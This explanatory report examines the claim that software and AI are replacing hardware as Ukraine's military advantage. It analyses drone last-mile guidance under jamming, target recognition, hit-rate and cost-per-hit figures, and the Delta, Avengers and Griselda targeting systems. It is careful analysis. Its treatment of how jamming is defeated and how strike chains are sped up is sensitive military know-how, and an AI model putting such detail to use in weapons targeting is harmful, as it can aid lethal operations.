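# The "war of algorithms" thesis: is software replacing hardware as Ukraine's military advantage?

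## What does the column claim, and what does a reader need to know to judge it?

The "war of algorithms" thesis is the claim that military advantage in the war between Russia and Ukraine is moving from hardware (drones, guns and vehicles) to software, especially artificial intelligence. Vitalii Kiro made this claim in "The drone war is over. The war of algorithms begins", an opinion column on the Ukrainian news site Ukranews. In late May 2026 another Ukrainian site, Censor.NET, summarised the column in English under the title *Ukraine says "war of algorithms" and new era of combat AI have begun*. This report's account of the column relies on that summary, which is only a few paragraphs long, so the original may well contain figures or qualifications that the summary leaves out.

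The thesis comes from one columnist, Kiro, rather than from the Ukrainian government. Censor.NET cites no minister, general or agency in support of it, and mentions the Ministry of Defence only as the source of earlier press reports about one project. Kiro does not seem to be a military specialist. He is probably the *Віталій Кіро* whose author page on OBOZ.UA, a third Ukrainian site, describes him as an AI strategist and business consultant born in Cherkasy, because the name, subject and dates fit, though the page does not mention the Ukranews column. His articles there deal with AI and jobs, the cost of AI agents and corruption in the customs service. He may still be right, but his word adds little on what works at the front, so the claims need other evidence.

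The slogan was in use before the column. Kirichenko (2024) wrote in *The Rush for AI-Enabled Drones on Ukrainian Battlefields* that both sides' use of AI was "gradually turning the war into a battle of algorithms". War Room (2025), an online journal of the US Army War College, published nearly the same words, qualified by "potentially".

Kiro's main addition is the claim that the change has already come. Ukrainian officials, who have every reason to like his argument, tend to put it in the future. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Defence Ministry's AI centre, did tell Reuters in June 2026 that AI was already shaping a new paradigm of warfare. But he expected a "war of operating systems" with Russia only in three to five years, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*, and only if the fighting continued that long, according to ForUA's *Штучний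 інтелект сформує нову модель ведення війни* (2026). Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov calls drone autonomy "the next step" in dev.ua's *Fedorov* (2026). *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported at the end of October that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as next year.

### The claims

In the order of Censor.NET's summary, Kiro argues that:

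1. The main technological advantage in modern warfare is gradually shifting from hardware to software and AI algorithms.
2. Ukrainian developers already put autonomous navigation, computer vision and AI-assisted guidance on small piloted drones, which makes the drones significantly more effective despite heavy Russian jamming.
3. Ukrainian organisations hold millions of hours of combat video from thousands of drone operators, a unique dataset for training military AI. It includes camouflaged equipment, night attacks and artillery work.
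4. Two Ukrainian platforms speed up analysis. Avengers recognises enemy equipment within seconds, and Griselda automates the analysis of intercepted communications and sends the results to command systems.
5. Ukraine has cut its adaptation cycle, the time from a change in enemy tactics or equipment to a working response at the front, from years to several weeks.
6. Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, has brought together hundreds of projects, and foreign firms are joining in. Kiro names the American software companies Palantir Technologies and Shield AI, the German arms maker Rheinmetall and the Turkish drone maker Baykar.
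7. The Line of Drones, a project to create a large unmanned zone along the front, is under way.
8. After the war Ukraine will have a global advantage in combat-tested AI and defence technology.
9. Specialists in military AI, robotics and autonomous systems are scarce, and this is one of the main obstacles.

The word "gradually" in the opening claim fits poorly with the title, according to which the drone war is over. More importantly, the large quantities in the list (millions of hours, thousands of operators, hundreds of projects) all measure what goes into the war effort. Censor.NET gives no hit rate or loss figure, and it mentions Russia only as the side that jams and changes its tactics, without discussing Russia's own software. Establishing that Ukraine has an advantage would require comparing the two armies.

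Ukraine has no formal definition of autonomy, and its military uses "autonomous systems" interchangeably with "unmanned systems", according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. An "autonomous combat system" in a Ukrainian text may therefore be a drone that a person controls for the whole flight.

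### Drones and the radio link

An FPV (first-person view) drone is a small, cheap drone that a pilot flies by watching live video from its camera, often straight into the target. The pilot relies on two radio signals, one that carries commands to the drone and one that carries the video back. Some drones also use satellite navigation to find their position.

Electronic warfare, or jamming, uses radio signals to cut or falsify these links. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that the drone uses, and if the noise is strong enough, the receiver can no longer pick out the faint, distant signal. The pilot then loses control of the drone or can no longer see its picture, depending on which link is jammed. Satellite signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, which makes them easy to jam. A transmitter can also imitate them, so that the drone calculates a false position.

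Both armies care so much about this because of the money involved. Ukraine's 7th Rapid Response Corps estimates in *Artificial Intelligence and Space Technologies* (2025) that five drones costing up to $3,000 each, or $15,000 at most in total, can destroy a tank worth several million dollars. A defender who can break the drones' radio link for the price of a transmitter saves the tank, so the corps counts electronic warfare among the key weapons of the war.

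By 2025 drones dominated the front. In *Gra o dron*, a study from the Warsaw research centre OSW, Nieczypor and Matuszak (2025) describe the scale of their use as unprecedented and say Ukraine's forces adopted them en masse because of their results on the battlefield. According to Kirichenko (2025), drones cause 70–80% of battlefield casualties. Wartime figures like this are estimates, but drones would be the main cause of casualties even if the true share were much lower. In *Is Ukraine the future of war?*, Ferdiko (2026) writes that the front line has widened into a "kill zone" 40 kilometres deep.

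Russia and Ukraine have both mass-produced drones and saturated the same front with them. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Killing machines* (2025) recalls that military theorists had instead expected a developed state's high-tech army to use automated weapons against less sophisticated opponents. The symmetry gives Kiro's argument much of its appeal, because if both sides have the drones, something else must give one side the advantage.

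Jamming pushed both sides towards two remedies. One is the fibre-optic drone, which its pilot controls through a thin cable that unwinds in flight, so radio noise does not affect the control link. The other is software that lets the drone find or follow a target when the link is poor. This includes last-mile guidance, which steers the drone through the final stretch to a target that a person has chosen. War Room presents AI targeting as the phase after the cable. The cable is an awkward case for the thesis because it addresses the same problem as the software but contains no algorithm.

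### How software learns to recognise a tank

Computer vision is software that finds, identifies or follows objects in images. Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* for Radio Svoboda quotes a speaker who is delighted that the AI spots a target from a kilometre away and marks it with a square, when you may not see it at all.

Developers train a model on examples instead of writing rules for what a tank looks like. They take frames from video, and people draw a box around each vehicle and label it, for example as "tank" or "truck". The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often millions, that takes in a frame and produces its own boxes and labels. A formula scores how far these are from the human ones, and the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to lower the score. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. The developers then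 test the model on labelled frames they held back, because it may do well on the training frames only by memorising them.

In that test, the model can miss tanks or mark other objects as tanks, and both errors matter. Suppose the held-back frames contain 100 tanks, and the model marks 90 objects as tanks, 80 of them correctly. It has found 80% of the tanks (recall), and 89% of its marks are correct (precision). Developers can set the model to mark objects on weaker evidence, and it will then usually find more tanks but also mistake more barns for tanks. The claim that Avengers recognises equipment "within seconds" describes only its speed, so a reader still needs both error rates before concluding that the system helps.

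A model also usually works best on images like those it was trained on. Snow, a different camera or a tank under netting can lower both percentages, and people then have to gather and label new examples. This is why footage matters so much to Kiro's argument, though raw video has to be labelled before it can be used for training. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that tracks the war, lists data, computing power and long testing among the requirements of AI drones. Both armies accept these requirements because they hope to need fewer pilots and to get past jamming. UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reported in September that AI helps drones to navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

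### Three meanings of "from hardware to software"

Kiro's central claim can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them can count against another.

The thesis can mean that software now adds more to each weapon's effect than further work on the hardware does. A fair test would fly the same drones against the same jamming, with equally good pilots, with and without the software. More hits with the software would support the claim. Finding no gain, or a gain that a fibre-optic cable could match, would undermine it. Reports from the front seldom allow this comparison, and if the best units get new software first, their results will overstate its effect. CSIS supports a modest version of the claim, saying that current AI is partial in scope but significantly enhances particular functions, including drone footage analysis, target recognition, tracking and navigation.

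A different claim is that software gives one side an edge over another with similar drones. If Ukraine and Russia both double their hit rates, both armies become deadlier and neither gains an edge. Evidence for the claim would have to show a gap in results that opens when one army fields better software and narrows when the other catches up. Gains from other causes would count against it, and there are some. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (August 2025) found that Russia's combination of drone tactics and adaptations was giving it important advantages and helping its advance on key towns. An analyst in *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, from the British defence institute RUSI, credits Ukraine's later improvement partly to better use of drones, but much more to better integration of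 drones, infantry and artillery. Such integration is a matter of organisation, not hardware or software, although shared software may help with it.

The boldest reading of the thesis, taken from Kiro's title, is that drones and mass production no longer decide the fighting. If that were true, drones would cause a falling share of losses, or an army with fewer drones but better code would beat one with more drones. Evidence that drones still dominate and that both sides are still straining to mass-produce them would undermine this reading.

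Even if the software is good, this conclusion does not follow, because hits equal the number of drones multiplied by the share that hit. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones and 20% of them hit, making 200 hits. Software that raises the rate to 40% gives 400 hits. Doubling the number of drones also gives 400, and doing both gives 800. An extra 100 drones would add 20 hits without the software and 40 with it. Better software makes mass production more valuable, so proof that the guidance works is, if anything, evidence against the column's title.

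One decent argument for the title is that pilots may run short before drones do. An army with full warehouses and too few trained pilots would gain nothing from another thousand drones, and the number it could use in combat would depend on software that lets one person handle several. But that army would still need the drones, and Fedorov himself describes the next step as cheap drones that search for targets and destroy them.

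Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, imagines a similar future in an interview that InternetUA's *Військовий пояснив, коли дрони з ШІ стануть масовими на війні* (2026) summarised on 27 November, with great numbers of drones and ground robots and people setting only the parameters. He thinks Ukraine is a step ahead of Russia here, but says such methods are only just emerging in the armed forces and expects more active use of AI and autonomy in a year or two. That timetable is hard to reconcile with the claim that a war of algorithms began in May. Firsov also says the data for AI to analyse would come from the nearly 10 million drones that Ukraine has built, since each left a record, whether it hit its target, fell short or destroyed a vehicle.

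## How does AI help a drone hit its target despite jamming?

Kiro's second claim is that onboard software makes small piloted drones significantly more effective under heavy jamming. This is the easiest part of the thesis to test. The software mainly guides a drone through the last few hundred metres, when the pilot can no longer steer it, and both researchers and manufacturers have quantified the results.

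### One strike, with and without the software

Suppose a pilot is flying an FPV drone at 100 km/h towards a tank that has its own jammer. CSIS estimates that the portable jammers Russia places around valuable equipment reach roughly 200–300 metres. Until the drone gets that close, the pilot sees and steers normally. At 300 metres, with about 11 seconds of flight left, the picture breaks up and commands stop getting through. The pilot can no longer correct the drone's course if a gust of wind pushes it aside, and a tank driving at 30 km/h will cover 90 metres in that time.

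With last-mile guidance, the pilot marks the tank on the screen while the picture is still clear, perhaps 500 metres out, and a small computer on the drone takes over steering. In the version that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated to CSIS, one algorithm tracks the target's position in the picture, another flies the drone, and a neural network (a trained model of the kind described above) keeps redrawing the target's outline as it moves. When the radio link fails at 300 metres, the drone keeps correcting its course because the onboard computer is steering it.

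Kakissis described a test flight of The Fourth Law's drone outside Kyiv in October 2026. An employee drove a car down a road, and the pilot selected the car on the monitor. After a red flash confirmed the lock, the pilot let go of the control stick, and the drone, which carried no explosive, flew itself to the car.

The pilot has to choose the target before the link fails, so a defender can respond by jamming earlier. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the head of one Ukrainian manufacturer complained in the summer of 2024 that Russia was placing jammers along the front line rather than near the targets, which made it hard to stay connected to a drone after launch. Last-mile guidance doesn't help a drone that never gets close enough for its pilot to see a target. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, partly solves this with "cruise control", a useful but simple autopilot function,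 hardly an advance in AI, that holds height, speed and direction through a jammed stretch so that the pilot can resume control on the far side.

The software also helps when nobody is jamming. Hills and buildings block radio signals, particularly as a drone descends, and Scroll.media's *Yaroslav Azhnyuk's The Fourth Law Attracts Investment* gives this problem, along with jamming, as a reason for the company's module. CSIS reports that signal delays also make pilots see the battlefield two to three seconds late. A vehicle at 30 km/h moves 17 to 25 metres in that time, and pilots find targets that cross their path or drive towards them especially hard to hit. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard now have a fibre-optic cable. The cable keeps the link working, but a person must still fly the drone all the way to impact.

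### Guidance, navigation and recognition

People often use "AI targeting" for several functions that solve different problems. In August 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Smart weapons*, distinguished last-mile guidance from camera navigation, which works out the drone's position when satellite signals are missing or false, and automatic target recognition, which finds and labels objects in the picture. A drone can have any one of the three without the others.

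Camera navigation matters most on long flights. The software matches the ground below to stored maps or satellite images. It can also estimate movement from how the ground shifts between frames, a method called visual odometry, but small errors add up. A 2% error puts a drone a kilometre off after 50 kilometres, and it needs a match with the map to correct itself. Altitude is another limit. The American drone maker Skydio told CSIS that its camera navigation at first worked only below 30 metres, because its cameras picked up too little detail from higher up, and that better software and more data raised the ceiling to 300 metres.

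Ukraine's long-range strike drones must cross a belt of jammers about 60 kilometres wide along the Russian border. An industry representative told CSIS that some of the advanced ones use basic AI to navigate. Yet the best-known of them, the Lyutyi, still relied mainly on manual control for its final approach as of CSIS's March 2025 study. It could navigate across part of Russia without a pilot but needed one at the end, whereas an FPV drone with last-mile guidance needs a pilot until the final approach.

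Onboard recognition gives the pilot more time. CSIS reports that the software now recognises targets at an average of 1 kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres, and at up to 2 kilometres in optimal conditions. A drone 300 metres from its target is already at the edge of a typical jammer's reach. Recognition at 1 kilometre would give the pilot in the example above another 700 metres, or 25 seconds, to check the object and lock on before losing the picture.

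Decoys and camouflage can make it harder for a drone to recognise its target. Euromaidan Press (2026) relays a ministry claim that the software on Ukraine's long-range drones can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat. It also reports that Russian forces have begun painting vehicles with zebra-like stripes to confuse computer vision. This suggests that Russia takes the software seriously, though paint is so cheap that an army might use it against a fairly weak threat. The cameras on ordinary FPV drones also limit recognition. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, said in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that models trained on footage from cheap analogue cameras can distinguish a tank from a person "but not more than that".

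Developers are also trying to combine the functions. The Kyiv Independent described a trial in which an American V-BAT reconnaissance drone photographed a parked car from every side and sent the pictures to a cheap strike drone, which used its own camera to find the same car. Light rain blurred the camera and sent the strike drone off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered without help. If the method worked reliably, it would extend last-mile guidance from hundreds of metres to a hundred kilometres or more, but it was still in testing.

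### Why developers use small models on cheap modules

The most capable AI models run in data centres, so a drone would need a data link to use one. Jamming cuts that link just when the drone needs it, so the model has to run on board. Real-time video runs at 30 or more frames a second, which leaves the model at most about 33 milliseconds to process each frame. The onboard computer also has to be cheap, because most FPV drones make one flight and explode. A small model needs fewer calculations per frame, so it can run on a small, inexpensive chip.

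A model for an FPV drone can be small, and so easier to build, because it only has to recognize a limited set of vehicles through one kind of camera from low altitude. Bondar told Breaking Defense, in *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, that the Ukrainians started with the idea of one huge platform that would do everything. They gradually found that they could train small models on very small datasets, often for a particular sector of the front and type of drone, and that these models were cheaper and easier to update. Most developers also start with free software. DroneXL (2026) reports that The Fourth Law's team built its image recognition on YOLO, an open-source computer vision framework.

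Selling the computer, its software and sometimes a camera as a separate module spreads the cost further. The Fourth Law can supply dozens of drone manufacturers without building all their drones, and it can change the software without redesigning any of them. Its TFL-1 module cost $50 to $100 when the company spoke to CSIS, and the Kyiv Independent later reported a price of roughly $70. But ZIR System, another Ukrainian developer, told CSIS that integrating its module with a new type of drone took from several weeks to a month.

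Software lets an ordinary FPV drone finish an attack alone, but what the software can do depends on the drone's chip and camera, and a better camera may improve the results as much as better code. This dependence on hardware complicates Kiro's division between hardware and software.

### What CSIS and the manufacturers report

The best-known figures come from the CSIS study, which Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Drone operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones have a success rate of only 10–15%, and that even highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. Autonomous navigation, which in the study includes last-mile guidance, raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so one or two drones can often do what used to take eight or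 nine.

CSIS summarises this as making a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. That is cautious, since a rise from 10–20% to 70–80% is an improvement of 3.5 to 8 times. The drone counts fit these percentages: one success for every eight or nine drones is a success rate of about 11–12%. But the counts are the same claim in another form, so they should not be treated as extra evidence.

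The study also reports that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in as little as 30 minutes to one day. This probably overstates the software's benefit slightly, because someone still needs the old piloting skills to fly an FPV drone to within sight of its target before the module takes over for the hardest few seconds.

The Fourth Law similarly claims that its TFL-1 makes a drone four times more likely to hit its target, as Defense One's *Thanks largely to robots, Ukraine is now talking about winning* reported in 2026. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, had earlier told the Kyiv Independent that, in preliminary results, one brigade's hit rate rose from 20% to 80%. That is also a fourfold increase, so the newer claim may well rest on the older result. The newer claim is the only field figure from 2026 in these reports, and it comes from the company that sells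 the TFL-1.

### When does a module pay for itself?

If each drone hits with probability *p*, an army needs on average 1/*p* drones per hit. At 20% that is five drones, and at 80% it is 1.25. A commander who wants to be at least 90% sure of a hit needs more: 11 drones at a 20% success rate and two at 80%. This assumes that every drone has the same independent chance of hitting, which is optimistic because a jammer that stops the first drone will probably stop the second. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) uses a more elaborate probabilistic model to simulate whole campaigns against weaker and equal opponents, but this simpler calculation is enough to judge a module.

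Let a drone cost *c* and the module *m*, and let *p*₀ and *p*₁ be the success rates without and with it. A hit costs *c*/*p*₀ without the module and (*c* + *m*)/*p*₁ with it. The module saves money if the second number is smaller, which rearranges to:

*m*/*c* < *p*₁/*p*₀ − 1

The module is worth buying if it raises the success rate by a larger percentage than it raises the drone's price. The 7th Rapid Response Corps gave a price of up to $3,000 per drone. Many FPV drones cost less, and the module adds a larger percentage to their price, so the table also includes an assumed $500 drone. The table uses a module price of $100, the top of the CSIS range, and a starting success rate of 20%.

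| Success rate with the module | Drones per hit | Cost per hit, $500 drone | Cost per hit, $3,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No module (20%) | 5.0 | $2,500 | $15,000 |
| 22% | 4.5 | $2,727 | $14,091 |
| 24% | 4.2 | $2,500 | $12,917 |
| 30% | 3.3 | $2,000 | $10,333 |
| 40% | 2.5 | $1,500 | $7,750 |
| 80% | 1.25 | $750 | $3,875 |

The module breaks even at a success rate of 24% on the cheap drone and 20.7% on the expensive one. It would still pay for itself on both with only a tenth of the claimed gain, which would raise the rate from 20% to 26% instead of the claimed 80%.

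So the case for buying modules is strong even if the manufacturers exaggerate badly. Large orders do not show that the fourfold figure is right, because a sensible army would place them for a far smaller gain. The formula also leaves out the saving in pilots' work. Raising the hit rate from 20% to 40% cuts the average number of missions a pilot flies per hit from five to two and a half, which may matter more than the money to an army short of pilots.

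The benefit depends heavily on the pilot's skill, and most of it goes to average pilots. For a skilled pilot who already hits 50% of the time, a rise to 70% means 1.4 times as many hits. For a pilot who can hit 80% unaided, the module is at best a backup.

If half of a fleet becomes three to four times as likely to hit and the other half stays the same, total hits rise by a factor of 2 to 2.5. Breaking Defense greatly overstated the gain when it suggested that giving guidance to about a million drones, half of Ukraine's planned purchases for 2025, could easily increase killing power twelvefold.

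### How far to trust the success rates

None of these figures comes from a controlled comparison. CSIS notes that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on the 70–80%. Their agreement is some evidence, but people in a small industry hear the same numbers, and some of them sell the modules. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

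The bigger problem is that the two rates may not be based on the same flights. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), a digest of David Hambling's article for that magazine, says jamming reportedly brings down at least half of FPV drones before they reach the target. Suppose 40 out of 100 drones lose their link before the pilot finds a target to lock on to, and guidance brings 80% of the other 60 to their targets, for a total of 48 hits. A manufacturer could honestly report an 80% success rate after lock-on, while the army saw 48% of its launches succeed. Comparing the 80% with an old rate based on every launch would make the software look much better than it was.

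Units may also save the software for easier targets, which would make it look more effective than it is. The commander of the National Guard's Typhoon drone unit, whom Hambling calls Michael, said that a target had to stand out clearly from its background for the software to lock on, and he recommended using it against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads. In a hypothetical case, pilots without the software hit 40% of vehicles in the open and 10% of those under trees, or 25% overall if they attack both equally often. A module that did nothing, used only in the open, would then appear to raise the hit rate from 25% to 40%.

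A hit also does not always disable the target. According to CSIS, current guidance brings a drone within a "reasonable" radius, so it will probably hit a tank but not necessarily its weakest point. If half of a good pilot's hits disabled a tank but only a third of the software's did, four times as many hits would disable about 2.7 times as many tanks. The VGI-9 lets the pilot make small corrections after the lock, but only while the link still works.

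Michael's tests were "quite inconclusive", and he said that a skilled pilot with a good setup could match the 80% hit rate that developers claimed. This is broadly consistent with the CSIS data, which also showed that skilled pilots start from a much higher rate. The evidence makes a doubling of the hit rate quite believable for an average pilot attacking a visible vehicle that carries a jammer. A fourfold gain across all launches, including those that never find a target, is much harder to believe.

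### Early failures and later progress

Russia ran into the problems first. Its Lancet-3, a drone that circles over an area before diving on a target, received an automatic lock-on mode in 2023. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. Later reports conflict. Breaking Defense wrote in March 2025 that Russia had apparently abandoned the feature, while Hambling wrote the same month that the problems seemed to have been solved and that Russian crews used lock-on in about a third of attacks. Russia may have withdrawn the feature and then brought it back.

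A Ukrainian manufacturer reported similar trouble in May 2025, two months after the CSIS study. After almost two years of testing machine vision, the manufacturer called it "raw" and said it worked "mediocrely" on the drones used along the front. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the manufacturer said that guidance generally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but that on quadcopters it had difficulty following moving targets, and that FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres.

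That is hard to reconcile with an average recognition distance of 1 kilometre. Both accounts could be true of different equipment, since it is much easier to recognise a tank in a field with a digital camera than a car beside a treeline with an analogue one. But the manufacturer's complaint is more persuasive than most of the praise, because the manufacturer had a strong commercial reason to praise the technology.

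The clearest progress since then is in tracking. Older systems follow a patch of pixels and lose the target when the patch changes. According to a July 2025 Kyiv Independent report, the TFL-1 instead uses neural networks to identify the target. If a truck drives into shadow, its pixels change but it is still recognisable as a truck. Azhnyuk says his software can now keep tracking a target in places such as shadows and treelines.

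The October 2026 test flight supports the same conclusion. The drone took over for the last 500 metres and followed a moving car, two things the manufacturer had said did not work in May 2025. The manufacturer staged the demonstration with one car on an open road, and Kakissis mentions no jammer. DroneXL notes that The Times put the guided phase at roughly 400 yards (365 metres), so 500 metres may be closer to the maximum than to the usual distance.

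The technology has also spread well beyond trials. Kakissis reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use The Fourth Law's drone, and LB.ua's *Ukrainian Defence Forces use more than 70 AI and computer vision systems* (2026) gives the Defence Ministry's count of AI products in service that August. Soldiers who choose a drone for their own sector would probably not keep choosing one that failed as often as the early versions did, but their choice is weak evidence of whether it doubles or quadruples their hits.

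Maksym Skoretsky, who heads electronic warfare for Ukraine's Land Forces, thinks the remaining problems are temporary. In dev.ua's *Artificial intelligence in FPV drones will make traditional electronic warfare useless*, he calls it "only a matter of time" before a pilot can mark a target, press one button and turn to the next drone. He argues that short-range jammers would then be irrelevant, and that even soldiers who detected the approaching drone would do so too late. He wants manufacturers to build systems that detect the launch instead, so that soldiers have time to take cover.

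## What do Delta, Avengers and Griselda do?

Last-mile guidance is useful only after someone has found a target and sent a drone towards it. Ukraine's armed forces now do much of that earlier work in Delta, their battle management software. It is a shared digital map and messaging system that gathers reports from sensors and helps assign targets to units. Avengers and Griselda, the two programs in Kiro's fourth claim, supply it with information from drone video, intercepted calls and soldiers' chats. Neither would be much use without a system like Delta to pass that information to people who can act on it, and much of what Delta does is not AI.

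### From a volunteers' map to an army-wide system

Delta began with Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that started using commercial drones to scout for the army in the Donbas in 2014. Part of the group later joined the armed forces and developed software there. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a June 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, traces Delta to a digital map that volunteers made in 2016 to show soldiers what was in front of them. Military leaders disbanded the unit in 2020, according to *Дроны, "Дельта" и другие* (2026) by Current Time, a Russian-language channel of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. Udinmwen's *Ukraine almost killed the platform that now coordinates its drone war* (2026) reports that Delta had 50 users just before the full-scale invasion in February 2022. It now has 200,000, about a fifth of Ukraine's roughly one million military personnel.

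After the invasion, Russian strikes on command posts forced commanders to disperse, so they needed a common picture of the battlefield. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French institute Ifri, that brigades adopted Delta unevenly in 2022 and that soldiers moved information between apps by sending screenshots. The defence ministry authorised the system in 2023. In August 2025 the ministry announced in *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels* that commanders at every level would use Delta as the single source for exchanging data.

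### One sighting, from video to strike

Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a Russian howitzer under some trees, 5 kilometres from the nearest Ukrainian strike crew. The video travels over a satellite or ground link into Vezha, Delta's module for live drone footage, where several analysts can watch the same stream. Avengers, which runs inside Vezha, draws a box around a shape and labels it as artillery. An analyst checks the label, then logs the howitzer's type and position with a screenshot. CSIS found that, as of March 2025, people still did most of this classifying and logging, although the software's share was growing.

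The howitzer then appears on Delta Monitor, the live map that soldiers open on a phone, tablet or laptop. A module called Target Hub divides targets between neighbouring units so that they don't both attack the same one. A commander approves the strike and a crew launches a drone. Another module, Mission Control, records the drone's type, launch point, route and task. If the army confirms the hit, the unit earns points, which it can exchange in Delta's online shop for drones, jammers and other equipment.

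The time from detection to strike depends mostly on how long people take to coordinate and how long the drone takes to fly. Kostiuk and colleagues report that satellite links allowed strikes less than five minutes after detection. They also describe Armor, a separate Ukrainian program for armoured units and indirect fire, which aims to cut coordination time from more than 25 minutes to between five and seven. An FPV drone flying at 100 km/h needs another three minutes to cover 5 kilometres. If coordination took 25 minutes, the drone would arrive after 28, and if it took six, after nine. A howitzer crew that needs 15 minutes to fire and drive away would escape in the first case but not in the second.

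In August 2026, the Ukrainian news site ZN.ua summarised a New York Times investigation as showing that Delta cuts the time between detection and strike to seconds. That is impossible if a drone still has to fly to its target. It may be true of the time information takes to pass from one screen to another, or of a strike by a drone already overhead.

Some of Delta's savings come from simple record-keeping, which doesn't need a neural network. In August 2024 a deputy defence minister said that Delta generated more than 35,000 reports a month, which would otherwise have taken soldiers 18,000 hours, according to *Ukrainian military destroys 4 mln enemy objects worth $15 bln* by Interfax-Ukraine (2024). That is about half an hour per report, or the full-time work of roughly 100 people. Mission Control has since replaced two paper forms.

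### Where "within seconds" comes from

Avengers also started with volunteers. In 2022 they labelled footage from fixed cameras along Ukraine's main roads and trained models to recognise the Russian columns driving past. When Russia retreated from the north and the columns disappeared, that footage lost much of its value. The team moved on to drone video, in which vehicles appear at many sizes and angles. Here too, small specialised models worked better than a single large model.

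Kiro's "within seconds" probably goes back to the defence ministry's figure of 2.2 seconds. In *Order on implementing DELTA provides Defence Forces with a legal framework*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine gave 2.2 seconds as the average detection time, with an accuracy of approximately 70% in identifying unique pieces of equipment. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) repeated both figures that October. In an undated text prepared for Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Defence Tech Ecosystem*, the ministry instead put the time at "as little as 2.2 seconds", which would make the figure the best case rather than the average. The ministry does not specify when timing starts. At 30 frames a second, 2.2 seconds of video is 66 frames. A model should need far less time to label one picture, so the figure may include a stream delay or a wait for the same object to appear in several frames.

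Avengers' detection rate matters more than its speed. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine most recently claimed, in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* (August 2026), that the system detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time, by day and by night. But the ministry can calculate a percentage of "all" targets only for footage in which somebody has already counted them, so a tank that neither the software nor the people noticed would be left out. The Avengers team keeps a separate set of test images, which includes tanks under netting and in bushes, but the ministry doesn't say whether the 70% comes from that set.

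It also gives no rate of false alarms, only an assurance in 2025 that updates had "significantly reduced" them. Suppose two systems each detect 70% of the 100 vehicles in some footage. If the first also marks 30 bushes and barns, an analyst who spends ten seconds on each mark will need about 17 minutes to check them all. If the second marks 630 bushes and barns, the analyst will need almost two hours.

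The same 2025 statement mentions fewer "repeated triggers on static objects", which casts some doubt on an older figure. In September 2024 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced, in *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, that Avengers was finding 12,000 pieces of equipment a week. If the software sometimes reported the same parked tank more than once at that time, the number of separate vehicles was lower.

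There seems to be no public independent test of any of this. The defence publisher Janes repeated the 70% in August 2026 but attributed it to the ministry. The ministry's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* cites an independent assessment of Delta with Vezha and Avengers installed, but that assessment concerned cybersecurity. *Bundeswehr Shows Interest in Ukrainian DELTA Situational Awareness System* (Safronov, 2026) reports that the German army has tested Delta in drone exercises. A week later, Germany signed a letter of intent to become the first foreign country with access to Delta, according to *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine's DELTA* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026). A NATO army's interest is a good sign for the system as a whole, but an army could want the shared map regardless of Avengers' detection rate. Germany's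 access will not include Ukraine's combat data.

Avengers also analyses only a small part of the video. It processes more than 100,000 streams a month, while Delta carries more than 75,000 a day, or about 2.3 million a month. Unless the ministry counts the two differently, that is roughly one stream in 23. This may well be deliberate. Video analysis takes a lot of computing power, so in 2025 the Vezha team reserved after-the-fact analysis for difficult footage, such as video from high altitude, and left the clear pictures from low-flying drones to people. A program that finds 70% of the targets is valuable when nobody would otherwise have examined the video properly, even if a rested analyst would do better on any one stream.

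### Griselda and the 99%

Griselda processes soldiers' chat messages and intercepted Russian conversations, Oleksiy Teplukhin, the founder of the Ukrainian company that makes it, told CSIS. Soldiers still use group chats, on Signal for example, to report what they have seen, and some channels receive thousands of messages a day, far more than anyone at the front can read. Processing intercepted conversations used to require something like a call centre full of people to listen, transcribe and pick out the important parts.

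If someone writes that three trucks are standing by a grain store and are about to drive north, Griselda extracts the type of object, the number, the place and the direction into a record that other software can sort and put on a map. It has to transcribe intercepted calls first. It also builds a graph of the links between people, places and events, so that an analyst can see that two calls a week apart concern the same depot. The records go to Delta, and a nearby drone crew can check the report from the air. The check is important because the speaker may be mistaken or lying, and software can easily confuse two villages with the same name.

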